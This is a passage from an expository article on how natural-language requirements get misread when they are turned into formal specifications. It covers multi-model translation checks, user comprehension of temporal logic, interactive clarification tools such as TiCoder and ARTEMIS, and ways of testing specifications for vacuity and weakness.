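| Bayless and colleagues | 1 | 22 of 519 | 332 of 1,047 (31.7%) | 93.8% |
| Bayless and colleagues | 3 | 13 of 519 | 163 of 1,047 (15.6%) | 92.6% |
| An and colleagues | 1 | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 92.2% |
| An and colleagues | 3 | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 94.4% |

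Both papers emphasize "soundness", which here means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Requiring agreement raised it from 98.6% to 99.2% in the first evaluation and from 98.4% to 99.4% in the second. However, a service that rejected every answer would score 100%, and much of the improvement came from approving about half as many answers. The share of approvals that were right fell slightly in the first evaluation and rose slightly in the second, so the evidence that agreement makes an approval more trustworthy is weak.

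AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. But the strict setting got only about 42% of all decisions right, the usual measure of accuracy, in both evaluations because it rejected most correct answers. An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable where a wrong approval does real harm, since the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. Nearly all the authors work for AWS, which sells the service. Their extended dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements.

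The three models translate the chatbot's answer, while AWS formalizes the policy separately. A wrong reading of the policy can affect every later check. Bayless and colleagues found an example in one airline's refund policy, under which a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund if the departure is at least five hours late. The policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Even if all three models translate a chatbot's answer identically, the system could still check it against the wrong rule.

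People spent several hours reviewing the formal version of that policy. In a test of 62 statements and answers, their changes raised the number of correct approvals from 11 to 20 and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0. The test is small, and the reviewers had used some of its questions during their review. Bayless and colleagues conclude that only people with authority over a policy can settle its intended meaning.

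Disagreement about an answer can still expose a badly defined variable. In an AWS example, the variable tenureMonths has the description "How long the employee has worked". If an employee mentions two years of service, one model might record 2 and another 24. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites such descriptions automatically to reduce ambiguous results. As with VERIMED, fewer disagreements may mean only that the new description imposes one reading.

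The models can also agree because the vocabulary cannot express a relevant fact. AWS warns that its service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so users should read that list even when the answer passes.

### Different models

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, compared formulas from four language-model generators for requirements about the order of events. Because these requirements concern order, an example that distinguishes two formulas must be a whole run rather than a single state. Their tool turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs the formula allows, and looks for runs that one automaton accepts and another rejects.

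One robot instruction is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. Read strictly, "first" means that the robot must not visit AP2 before AP1. The run AP2, AP1, AP2 breaks that rule, but it satisfies a looser reading that only requires the robot to visit AP1 before it settles at AP2.

The four generators wrote equivalent formulas 86.7% of the time on 98 short instructions, which averaged 9 words, but only 25.0% of the time on 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, which averaged 273 words. Longer texts leave more room for both mistakes and different readings, so the drop doesn't measure ambiguity alone.

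Saha and colleagues also checked the short instructions by hand. Their counts imply that 21 of the 98 were ambiguous, 14 because of timing and 7 because of words such as "there" that could refer to more than one place. But the generators produced conflicting formulas for only 13 of the 98, so their formulas were equivalent for at least 8 ambiguous instructions. Several generators can therefore default to the same reading of an ambiguous instruction, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes.

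Different models are still worth using when an error would have serious consequences, because they may default to different interpretations. At least one should have had no part in writing the program, or the specification and the program may share a misreading. For a quick first check, repeated translations from one good model are enough. Adding a weak model may only introduce mistranslations that somebody has to sort out.

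### How many translations

Suppose a requirement has two readings and a model chooses the rarer one with probability s each time, independently of its other attempts. The probability that N translations all agree, so that nobody notices the ambiguity, is

(1 − s)ᴺ + sᴺ.

| Chance of the rarer reading (s) | 3 translations | 5 translations | 10 translations | 20 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
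| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five translations usually reveal an ambiguity if the model produces two readings equally often, but they miss a third of the cases in which it produces one reading 80% of the time. Finding 95% of those cases takes 14 translations, and it takes 59 if the less common reading appears only 5% of the time.

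Five translations of each requirement are a sensible start, with 15 or 20 for requirements where a misreading could cause serious harm. More translations won't help if the model never produces the reading the user meant. In that case, the writer can try another model, or ask the same one for a formula that captures a less obvious reading and use the solver to confirm that it differs from the original formula.

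### What to do with a disagreement

The writer should first compare the distinguishing example with the text. If the text clearly settles the case, one of the formulas is a mistranslation, and the writer can discard it. If the models used different variables for the same thing, or the same variable in different ways, AWS recommends writing clearer descriptions and merging variables that overlap. It advises against lowering the required level of agreement to get rid of the warnings, because that lets more wrong translations through.

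A majority vote is a poor way to settle a real ambiguity, because four matching translations out of five may only reflect the model's default interpretation. Having another model choose has the same weakness. NeuroSTAR uses a judging step to decide which disputed runs fit the text, then has the generators revise their formulas. For the driving laws, the final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness in 89 of 106 cases, but this doesn't show how many were fully correct.

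If the text allows both readings, the writer should ask the user about the example that distinguishes them. AWS likewise tells developers to ask the user for clarification when a translation is ambiguous, and then to check the answer again. If the user says either behaviour is fine, the specification should allow both.

A concrete example is more useful than a warning that two formulas differ. Hall and Eiers found something similar when they had Claude answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. When VERIMED rejected an answer and listed only the requirements it violated, Claude eventually got 80.0% of the questions right. When VERIMED also supplied a counterexample, Claude got 98.5% right. An answer counted as right if it followed from VERIMED's own formal specification, so an answer based on a misreading in that specification would also have counted.

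## Asking the user which reading is meant

A distinguishing example shows where the formulas differ, but only the user can say which behaviour she meant. The writer therefore has to show her a formula, a sentence in restricted English, or an example of what the program would do, and ask whether it is right. People judge some of these much better than others.

### Reading formulas

Engineers often use *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic, to state requirements about the order of events. For a light that is on or off at each step, G(on) means it is on at every step, F(on) means it is on at some step, and X(on) means it is on at the next step. "on U pressed" means somebody eventually presses the switch and the light stays on until then.

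In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand such formulas. They collected typical mistakes from a class of 90 students, then gave a refined set of questions to 57 students in the next year's class, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 later students who reasoned aloud.

| Wrong answers by task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
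|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether one run satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The bottom row comes from their counts of answers that revealed a misconception, such as 64 of 513 in the first group. The rows are only roughly comparable, because each task used different questions and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Still, people did best when judging a single run. A user who judges a run by what she wants has an even easier task, since she doesn't have to understand the formula.

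Much of the confusion involved the U (until) operator. About half of the 57 students wrongly thought that "on U pressed" could hold even if nobody ever pressed the switch. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out "always", so a rule meant for every step applied only to the first.

Some of the wrong answers came from ambiguous questions. For example, Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light would be on now or later, but some students wrote a formula that required it to be off first, which is at least as natural a reading. The 57 students gave 18 such answers, which Greenman and colleagues classed as reasonable variants. After they reworded the questions, only one more appeared. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon (2025) reanalysed data on LTL mistakes and found that implied meanings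 could play a part in nearly half of the novices' errors.

Checking a whole specification is harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications for a game of capture the flag, in which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a stationary red team. Each specification limited the plans blue could follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The formulas used signal temporal logic, which adds quantities and time limits to LTL. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

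On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, usually recognizing the valid ones but being wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A specification that allows a losing plan is too weak, which is the worst kind of error to miss in verification.

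Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 most familiar were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. All the participants were new to this task, so engineers who check specifications daily may do better. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications, and none had tested that claim on anyone except the papers' own authors.

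### Notations that read like English

Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification as a formula, a decision tree or indented lines of English. They preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

Several restricted notations use English-like sentences. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, gives writers a few patterns, such as "When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]". In FRETish, the language of NASA's requirements tool FRET, each sentence also has exactly one translation into temporal logic. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes FRETish's six fields. In "while armed, upon smoke, the panel shall immediately satisfy alarm", the fields are the scope ("while armed"), the condition ("upon smoke"), the component ("the panel"), the word "shall", the timing ("immediately") and the response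 ("alarm").

The condition can start with "upon" or "whenever". "Upon smoke" requires the response when smoke first appears, and "whenever smoke" requires it at every step with smoke. If there is smoke for three steps and the alarm sounds only in the first, the run satisfies the "upon" version but violates the "whenever" version. The tool gives each sentence only one meaning, but the two words mean nearly the same in everyday English, so a user could approve "upon smoke" believing that the alarm would keep sounding.

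Greenman and colleagues saw this happen with the word "after". Their students used Electrum, a language that spells out LTL operators in English, where "after(Red)" means the red light is on at the next step. Some students were asked to say that the light goes off at the next step and on again at the one after that, and wrote "Red after (not Red)", as if "after" joined two clauses. Electrum accepted the text because it silently put an "and" between neighbouring terms. One such formula required the light to be on and off at once, which no run can satisfy. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" for the following class. They also persuaded the board of Alloy, the language Electrum extends, to stop adding "and" between terms on the same line, so this mistake now causes an error.

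Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed a formal query language with this danger in mind. It describes tasks for Ansible, a system that configures remote computers from a central one called the controller. For example, "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. Their language requires the writer to specify which, as in "from remote /tmp to controller /backup". It also hides details that the user can't be expected to know. The user reads "install numpy", and a separate knowledge base supplies the package's name, which on Debian is python3-numpy. The user doesn't have to answer a question they might get wrong, but somebody else has to make sure that the knowledge base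 is right.

On 21 tasks, their verifier proved correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures don't measure whether users understand the queries. Users may well find it easier to distinguish "remote" from "controller" than "upon" from "whenever", because they already know the first two as different machines. A restricted notation still helps the writer, because it requires a choice that ordinary English leaves open. But a user's approval of the resulting sentence is weak evidence that it matches what she meant, unless she has also seen which behaviour it permits and forbids.

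### Questions about examples

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks users about single inputs and outputs. The paper's running example is a request for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". It isn't clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count.

TiCoder works in five steps:

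1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, such as "the result for aa_bb_cc is true".
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It scores each test by how evenly the programs split. If a programs pass and b fail, the score is min(a, b) / max(a, b), or 0 if no program does either.
4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it is right. She can answer yes, no or undefined, where "undefined" means that the function need not work on that input.
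5. After a yes, it discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined" it discards nothing.

It then repeats from step 3, scoring the tests again on the remaining programs, until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions. Suppose two of three programs return true for "aa_bb_cc" and one returns false. The test scores ½, and if the user answers no, one program remains. A test that all three pass scores 0, because neither answer would help choose between them. In a second version of TiCoder, the user also supplies the right output when a test is wrong.

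Fakhoury and colleagues tried both versions on 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri, one of the designers, later called them professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, one without questions and one with each version. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five.

| Help given | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
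|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Two yes-or-no questions | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Two questions about the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on at most 15 judgements. The set-up also favoured TiCoder, because Fakhoury and colleagues had picked tests that were sure to catch one or two of the faulty programs, which left people who answered correctly with fewer programs to inspect. The participants worked from a written description of what the function should do, so the study measured how well people apply a stated intent rather than whether they recognize their own.

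In one task, people's answers depended on whether they were asked to confirm an output or supply it themselves. The function had to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3.

A proposed answer probably reminded people that counting started at 0. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have noticed if the test had wrongly proposed 3. Siu and colleagues found a tendency to approve, which makes this more likely. On another task, though, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who saw them in the yes-or-no version rejected them.

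A safer form would show the result under each reading side by side and let the user choose, with "none of these" as an option. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend asking people which of several whole specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. A user who sees [1, 2, 3, 4] next to [1, 3, 4] can't simply approve the first result she is shown.

Two larger tests of TiCoder used a correct program in place of the user, so the answers were never wrong. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, by Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, reports that the first program suggested by OpenAI's early Codex model was correct on 48% of tasks before any questions, 70% after one question and 85% after up to five. Fakhoury and colleagues later reported an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions, across four models and two sets of tasks.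 If a real user answers one question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that people can skip a question.

Examples also cover only the cases they mention, which is why Councilman and colleagues argue against using them as the specification. They add that good tests can be hard to find. For example, running "import numpy" seems to show that numpy is installed, but it also succeeds if the current folder contains a file called numpy.py. The objection has less force when examples serve only to choose between complete formal readings, because the user's answer about one list selects a formula that covers all lists.

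### Examples for rules about time

For a requirement about the order of events, an example is a whole run, which can be long and involve many signals. Splitting up the sentence can make the user's task smaller. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues built nl2spec, which translates English into LTL and shows *sub-translations*, which are fragments of the sentence paired with fragments of the formula. The user can add, edit or delete these pairs without understanding the entire formula.

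Cosler and colleagues give an example that starts with "Globally" and requires that two grants, numbered 0 and 1, "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". The tool translates this as G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a). The fragment "do not hold at the same time" corresponds to ¬(g0 ∧ g1), which is easy to check. They call the whole translation correct, but it is only one reading. U requires permission to come eventually, and G applies that requirement at every step, so permission must keep coming forever. A run in which permission never comes and the two grants never coincide violates the formula, though many users would accept it. A user who makes the common mistake about U would probably miss this when checking the fragments, but would notice it if she saw the run and learned that the formula forbids it.

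Mendoza and colleagues also argue that checking fragments of a formula can be as hard as writing them. Their tool, ARTEMIS, instead shows the user short runs. It first has a language model split the requirement into parts and translate each part into FRETish. The user confirms that the parts leave nothing out and add nothing. ARTEMIS then generates runs that distinguish the candidate translations of one part at a time.

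In the paper's main example, an aircraft must pull up automatically when its sensors exceed a limit, if the pilot isn't in control and nothing has failed. The model gives two translations of "exceeding sensor limits": "upon limit" and "whenever limit". A run that distinguishes them doesn't need to show who is in control or what has failed, so the user has fewer signals to look at. When the ambiguity is in how the parts of a sentence fit together, as in "a badge and a code or an escort", the user may still need to see a run for the whole sentence.

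Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier tools on five collections of real requirements. They also report that the effort of checking fell by a factor of 2.52 on average for requirements with more than ten candidate translations.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start from a very large set of formulas instead of a few translations. Their tool lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the runs the user has labelled so far. It takes the simplest as its current guess, finds a run that another formula on the list would label differently, and asks the user to label that run.

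In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the tool's candidate formula required only that a delivery follow every pickup. The tool asked about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which this formula allowed, and the answer "no" ruled the formula out. Given a hint in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup, the tool needed 16 labels to reach the right formula, compared with 20 without the hint.

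Roy and Huang tested the tool on 36 target formulas. When it compared every rival, it identified all of them, using an initial ten labels and fewer than seven more on average. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect hints never kept the tool from finding the right formula as long as it used them only to decide which rivals to try first. A tool that asks users to explain their answers should therefore use the explanations to choose the next question, not to exclude formulas. A simulated user gave all the answers in this study too, so it doesn't show how often people would mislabel runs or how many they would be willing to label.

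### How many questions

Suppose a shop's rule is "Members and guests with a code get free delivery until 5 June if the order costs at least €50". Members may or may not need a code, 5 June may or may not count, and the shop may or may not give free delivery on smaller orders. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Two yes-or-no questions have only four possible combinations of answers, so at least two of the eight readings would share a combination, and nobody could tell them apart. If all eight are equally likely, the user has to answer at least three questions. Three are enough here, one for each ambiguity:

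- Must a member without a code get free delivery on a €60 order on 4 June?
- Must a guest with a code get it on a €60 order on 5 June?
- May the shop give it on a €10 order?

Finding the intended reading among n equally likely ones takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no questions. The number of questions stays close to this minimum only if each one splits the remaining readings roughly in half, which TiCoder and ARTEMIS are both designed to do. Comparing readings two at a time can take up to n − 1 questions, or seven for eight readings.

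If one reading is much more likely than the others, asking about it first lowers the average number of questions. With one reading at 65% and seven at 5% each, the average falls to two, though a user who meant one of the less likely readings may have to answer four. This works only if some example distinguishes the likely reading from all the others.

Asking the user which reading is meant works only if the right one is among the candidates. Suppose a user asks a tool to remove duplicates from a sensor log, meaning only adjacent repeats, so that [1, 1, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 1]. The tool considers only the two usual readings, which are to keep one copy of each value or to delete every value that appears more than once. It asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. The user says no, so the tool keeps one copy of each value and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. This is also wrong, because the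 list has no adjacent repeats and should stay unchanged.

When the user's answers have ruled out every reading but one, the tool should still ask her to confirm the result of that reading before accepting it [1, 2, 3, 4]. If she says no again, no candidates remain, so either the right reading was missing from the candidates or one of her answers was a mistake. The writer should then ask her what the result ought to be.

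Roy and Huang guarantee that their tool finds the right formula only if that formula is among those the tool searches. The tool can also test the final formula on new random runs. If a formula gives the wrong verdict on more than 5% of such runs, the chance that it passes 59 in a row is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. But few people would label 59 runs for one requirement, and random runs rarely include unusual cases such as a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

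Sometimes the user hasn't decided which reading she wants, and neither "yes" nor "no" lets her say so. TiCoder's "undefined" answer is for inputs on which the function need not work, so it doesn't cover this case. Forcing her to answer would remove a reading she might later prefer.

| Answer | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| "Either is fine" | Allow both behaviours in the specification |
| "That can't happen" | Write it as a precondition, and have the program reject such inputs if they occur anyway |
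| "I haven't decided" | Have the program stop or refer the case to a person until somebody decides |
| "I don't understand the question" | Choose a simpler example |

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes up somebody's time, so the writer can't ask about every word. Let p be the chance that the reading she would otherwise use is wrong, L the cost if it is, and c the cost of asking. She should ask if

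p × L > c.

Suppose a shop's voucher is "valid until 5 June". The programmer plans to accept it on 5 June but thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager meant otherwise. If so, about 300 customers will wrongly get €10 off, which costs €3,000. Asking the manager takes €20 worth of the two people's time. The expected loss without asking is 0.2 × €3,000 = €600, so the programmer should ask. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 20 / 3,000, or about 0.7%. If the only consequence were a €30 correction to a banner, the expected loss would be €6, and the programmer should choose a reading and note it.

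The rule assumes that the answer is always right. If the manager gives a wrong answer with probability e, and both mistakes cost the same, then the condition becomes

(p − e) × L > c.

With e = 5%, asking still reduces the expected loss by 0.15 × €3,000 = €450 and costs €20. But if the manager were wrong half the time, as people were about [1, 2, 4, 6], following the answer would raise the expected loss from €600 to €1,500, so a badly designed question can be worse than not asking.

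For verified software, the loss from a wrong reading also includes the work of redoing the specification, the program and the proof, so it's best to ask the user before anyone starts on the proof. The programmer has to estimate how likely a wrong reading is. If a solver finds that repeated translations of the requirement disagree, the probability is clearly not negligible, but agreement doesn't make it zero. For a dialysis machine, the potential loss is so large that almost any real ambiguity justifies a question.

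Coding agents also have to decide whether to ask the user which reading is meant. Lahiri points out that developers increasingly accept generated code with little or no review. For these developers, a question from the agent may be the only chance to catch a misreading. But agents strongly tend towards a default reading. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to copy a file, meaning a copy within the remote computer. All six wrote only code that copied the file from the controller, perhaps because Ansible's copy command does so by default. This was one request, and the models had to produce code, so the result doesn't measure how often agents ask when they are free to.

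In TiCoder, the software around the model compares the candidate programs and asks the user when they differ, so it doesn't rely on the model to detect an ambiguity. That would not have helped with this request, because all of the programs copied in the same direction. An agent also needs an estimate of L, which it can't get by comparing programs. How much harm overwriting a file does depends on what is in the file and whether a backup exists.

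A developer can partly make up for this with fixed rules, such as having the agent always ask before it deletes, overwrites or sends anything if the request doesn't name the exact target. The agent can also ask after it has written the program. Councilman and colleagues' verifier can list actions and assumptions in a program that go beyond the formal query, such as installing extra software or assuming that a certain user account exists. The user could then confirm or reject each one before the program runs. Councilman and colleagues skipped this step in their evaluation and accepted any program that satisfied the query.

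## Testing a specification before relying on it

The user's answers settle which reading to formalize, but the writer can still get the formula wrong or leave something out. Programmers can test a specification much as they test code before relying on it, as Richard Kemmerer proposed in 1985. The easiest tests need only the specification and the program, so a tool can run them without asking anybody. These tests can't distinguish one sensible reading from another, which requires examples of right and wrong behaviour or a second specification that somebody already trusts.

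### Can the condition ever arise?

A specification is vacuous if its condition is never met, as with the array whose length had to be greater than 0 and less than 1. For a single function, the writer can use an SMT solver to check whether any input satisfies the precondition.

For a system that keeps running, the answer also depends on how the system behaves. Take a pump that must become idle after an alarm:

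G(alarm → F(idle))

A specification might require that whenever the alarm is on, the pump is idle then or later. If a mistake in the model keeps the alarm off forever, a model checker will report that this property holds.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues showed how to detect such vacuous passes automatically for a large class of formulas. In their experience verifying hardware at IBM, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. They said a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

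Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999), gave a more general definition. Part of a formula has no effect if somebody could replace it with any other formula and the verdict would stay the same. A property holds vacuously if it holds and some part of it has no effect. Nobody can try every replacement, but when the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough, namely the one that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. For the pump, two of these replacements are:

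- Put "false" in place of F(idle). The formula becomes G(alarm → false), which means that the alarm is never on. If the model satisfies this, the condition never arises.
- Put "true" in place of "alarm". The formula becomes G(F(idle)), which means that the pump keeps returning to idle whatever the alarm does. If the model satisfies this, the alarm makes no difference.

Each replacement requires one more run of the model checker. When the altered formula fails, the checker prints a trace that violates it. For G(alarm → false), the alarm sounds in this trace, and the pump later becomes idle because the original property holds. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an "interesting witness". The writer can show it to the user as an example of what the formula requires.

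A pump that drains a tank and rests every hour satisfies G(F(idle)), and probably nobody would object, but a pump that never starts satisfies it too. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, which qualifies IBM's claim that such passes "always" indicate one. They add that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest. Conditions that never arise are easy to find and usually a mistake, so it makes sense to look for them first.

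Vacuity has also affected software that handles money. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract, a program that manages funds on a blockchain, allowed double spending. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *IronSpec* that part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could still pass verification. People had inspected the contract by hand and missed this.

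### Would a useless program pass?

A postcondition can be too weak even when the precondition is fine. A quick check is to write a program that does as little as possible and try to verify it. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose postcondition requires only that each number in the output is no greater than the next. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this postcondition, so it passes verification.

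The fix is to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Requiring instead that the output equal the input would make the specification too strong, because a program could then satisfy it only on lists that are already in order.

AlphaVerus uses a language model to search for lazy programs. IronSpec, Goldweber and colleagues' tool for Dafny, has a much simpler sanity checker. The checker is about 300 lines long and examines only which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention, so it doesn't need to run the verifier.

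| What the sanity checker finds | Severity |
|---|---|
| No postcondition depends on the input | High |
| No postcondition restricts the output | High |
| The postconditions restrict only part of the output | Medium |
| The postconditions depend on only part of the input | Low |

The faulty sorting specification triggers a high-severity warning because it never mentions the input. On six open-source verified systems, the checker's warnings led Goldweber and colleagues to five specification bugs. Only one of the bugs came from a high-severity warning; the other four came from medium-severity warnings and took less than an hour each to find.

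Two of the five bugs were in an encryption library from AWS. The specifications of its main encryption and decryption functions were so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for every message and still verify. The library's real code appeared to be correct, but if a programmer had broken it in a later update, the verifier would not have warned them.

Four of these bugs occurred because the function returned a record with many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them, so a program could put anything in the others. Checking only that a postcondition mentions the input and output can easily miss this kind of problem. For example, "0 × output = 0 × input" mentions both, but any number satisfies it.

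### Changing the specification

*Mutation testing* is an old way to judge a set of tests. A tool makes small changes to a program, called mutations, and checks whether any test fails. IronSpec applies this idea to specifications, changing one operator or name at a time and checking whether the unchanged program still verifies.

If a program satisfies a stricter specification than the written one, the written specification allows behaviour that the program never shows. That behaviour may be harmless, or the writer may have forgotten to forbid it.

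For example, the shop with free delivery has the specification "cost ≥ 50 → free", and its program gives free delivery on exactly the orders that cost 50 or more.

| Altered specification | What happens |
|---|---|
| cost > 50 → free | The tool discards it, because it is weaker than the original and any correct program would pass |
| cost ≤ 50 → free | The proof fails, because the program charges for delivery on a €10 order |
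| cost ≥ 50 ↔ free | The proof succeeds, so somebody should look at the difference |

The test examines behaviours that the original specification allows but the altered one does not. In this example, these are free deliveries on orders below €50, and the manager can say whether the shop may offer them.

IronSpec filters the altered specifications in three steps. It uses the solver to discard any that are equivalent to or weaker than the original, discards those that have become vacuous, and then reruns the whole proof with each one that remains. It also compares those that pass all three steps with each other and shows the tester only the strongest.

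For preconditions, the tool instead looks for weaker versions under which the program still verifies. Suppose the precondition of a binary search allows only strictly increasing arrays. If the proof still succeeds after the tool changes < to ≤, the program can handle repeated numbers and the precondition excluded them unnecessarily.

Across 14 specifications, 61 mutations survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Many of the specifications were small examples with deliberate faults, but all 13 false alarms were among the 25 survivors from real systems. About half of the warnings for real systems therefore pointed to behaviour that was fine. Three more of those warnings concerned a part of the system's state that nothing else used.

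The remaining warnings led to two real bugs. One was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, whose specification allowed a program to answer every request with an error. Goldweber and colleagues found it in one to two hours, most of which they spent learning how the system worked. Checking a large system takes far more computing. Checking one part of the specification for QBFT, a protocol that keeps copies of a blockchain consistent, took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

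*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that changes the program instead of the specification. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to distinguish it from the original. Goldweber and colleagues decided against this approach, partly because a tool can't always determine whether a change affects the program's behaviour. In a loop that counts from 0 up to n, replacing "i < n" with "i ≠ n" doesn't affect behaviour, so the altered program verifies and the warning is false. But an altered program that does behave differently is easy to understand, because the user can run it and look at the output.

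Mutating the specification or the program is unlikely to expose a misreading of the user's intent that a strict specification shares with the program. There may be no stricter specification that the program still satisfies, and a program that behaves differently will fail verification.

### Examples of right and wrong behaviour

A specification is too strong if it rejects an example of correct behaviour, and too weak if it accepts an example of incorrect behaviour. Both kinds of example can also expose a misunderstanding of what the user intended, provided that whoever wrote them understood it correctly.

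Endres and colleagues used this idea to score postconditions that language models had written from plain-language descriptions, a task they call nl2postcond. They checked whether each postcondition held whenever a correct reference program ran on the available tests. Then they measured how many faulty versions of that program the postcondition rejected. A language model wrote the faulty versions, and the researchers grouped them by the tests they failed so that copies of the same mistake would not be counted separately.

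In a second experiment with large Java projects, the models' postconditions caught 64 historical bugs. Lahiri says these were one in eight of the bugs in the collection, and that some of them were missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers a program's properties by monitoring it as it runs. The method requires a postcondition that a computer can execute, but Dafny specifications often contain "for every" or "there is", and a computer can't try every integer.

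Lahiri therefore had the verifier test the specification on single cases, which he calls symbolic testing. The method needs no program at all:

1. Take a test with a known input and output, and replace the body of the function with those fixed values.
2. Ask the verifier to prove the postcondition. If it fails, the specification may reject a right answer.
3. Change the output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element, inserting a random one or flipping true to false.
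4. Ask the verifier to prove the postcondition for each changed output. The specification's score is the share of changed outputs for which the proof fails.

The task "find the shared elements from the given two arrays" shows why this is useful. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for it, and Misu and colleagues had read it and labelled it strong. With a and b for the arrays and r for the result, it requires that no element occurs twice in r and that

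∀x: x ∈ r → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b).

Everything in the result must be in both arrays, but nothing requires the result to contain everything the arrays share. The repair is to change → to ↔. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5, the two versions compare as follows:

| Result | Version with → | Version with ↔ |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5, 4] | Accepts | Accepts |
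| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 4, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |

The original version scored 0.6. A program that returned an empty list for any input arrays would have passed verification. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula is true of every correct answer, so a reader who checks only whether each line is true won't find it.

Lahiri was able to test 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and the scores mostly agreed with the labels people had given. Besides the specification for shared elements, he found at least two others labelled "strong" that were too weak. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could return a million for [1, 2] and still satisfy it.

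The method also detected GPT-4's misreading of "remove duplicates", because GPT-4's specification rejected the expected outputs, which came from the people who had written the task. Tests that use only the specification and the program could not have found this mistake.

A failed test can also mean that the test is wrong. Three specifications failed because somebody had miscopied values from the original tests, such as writing 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5.

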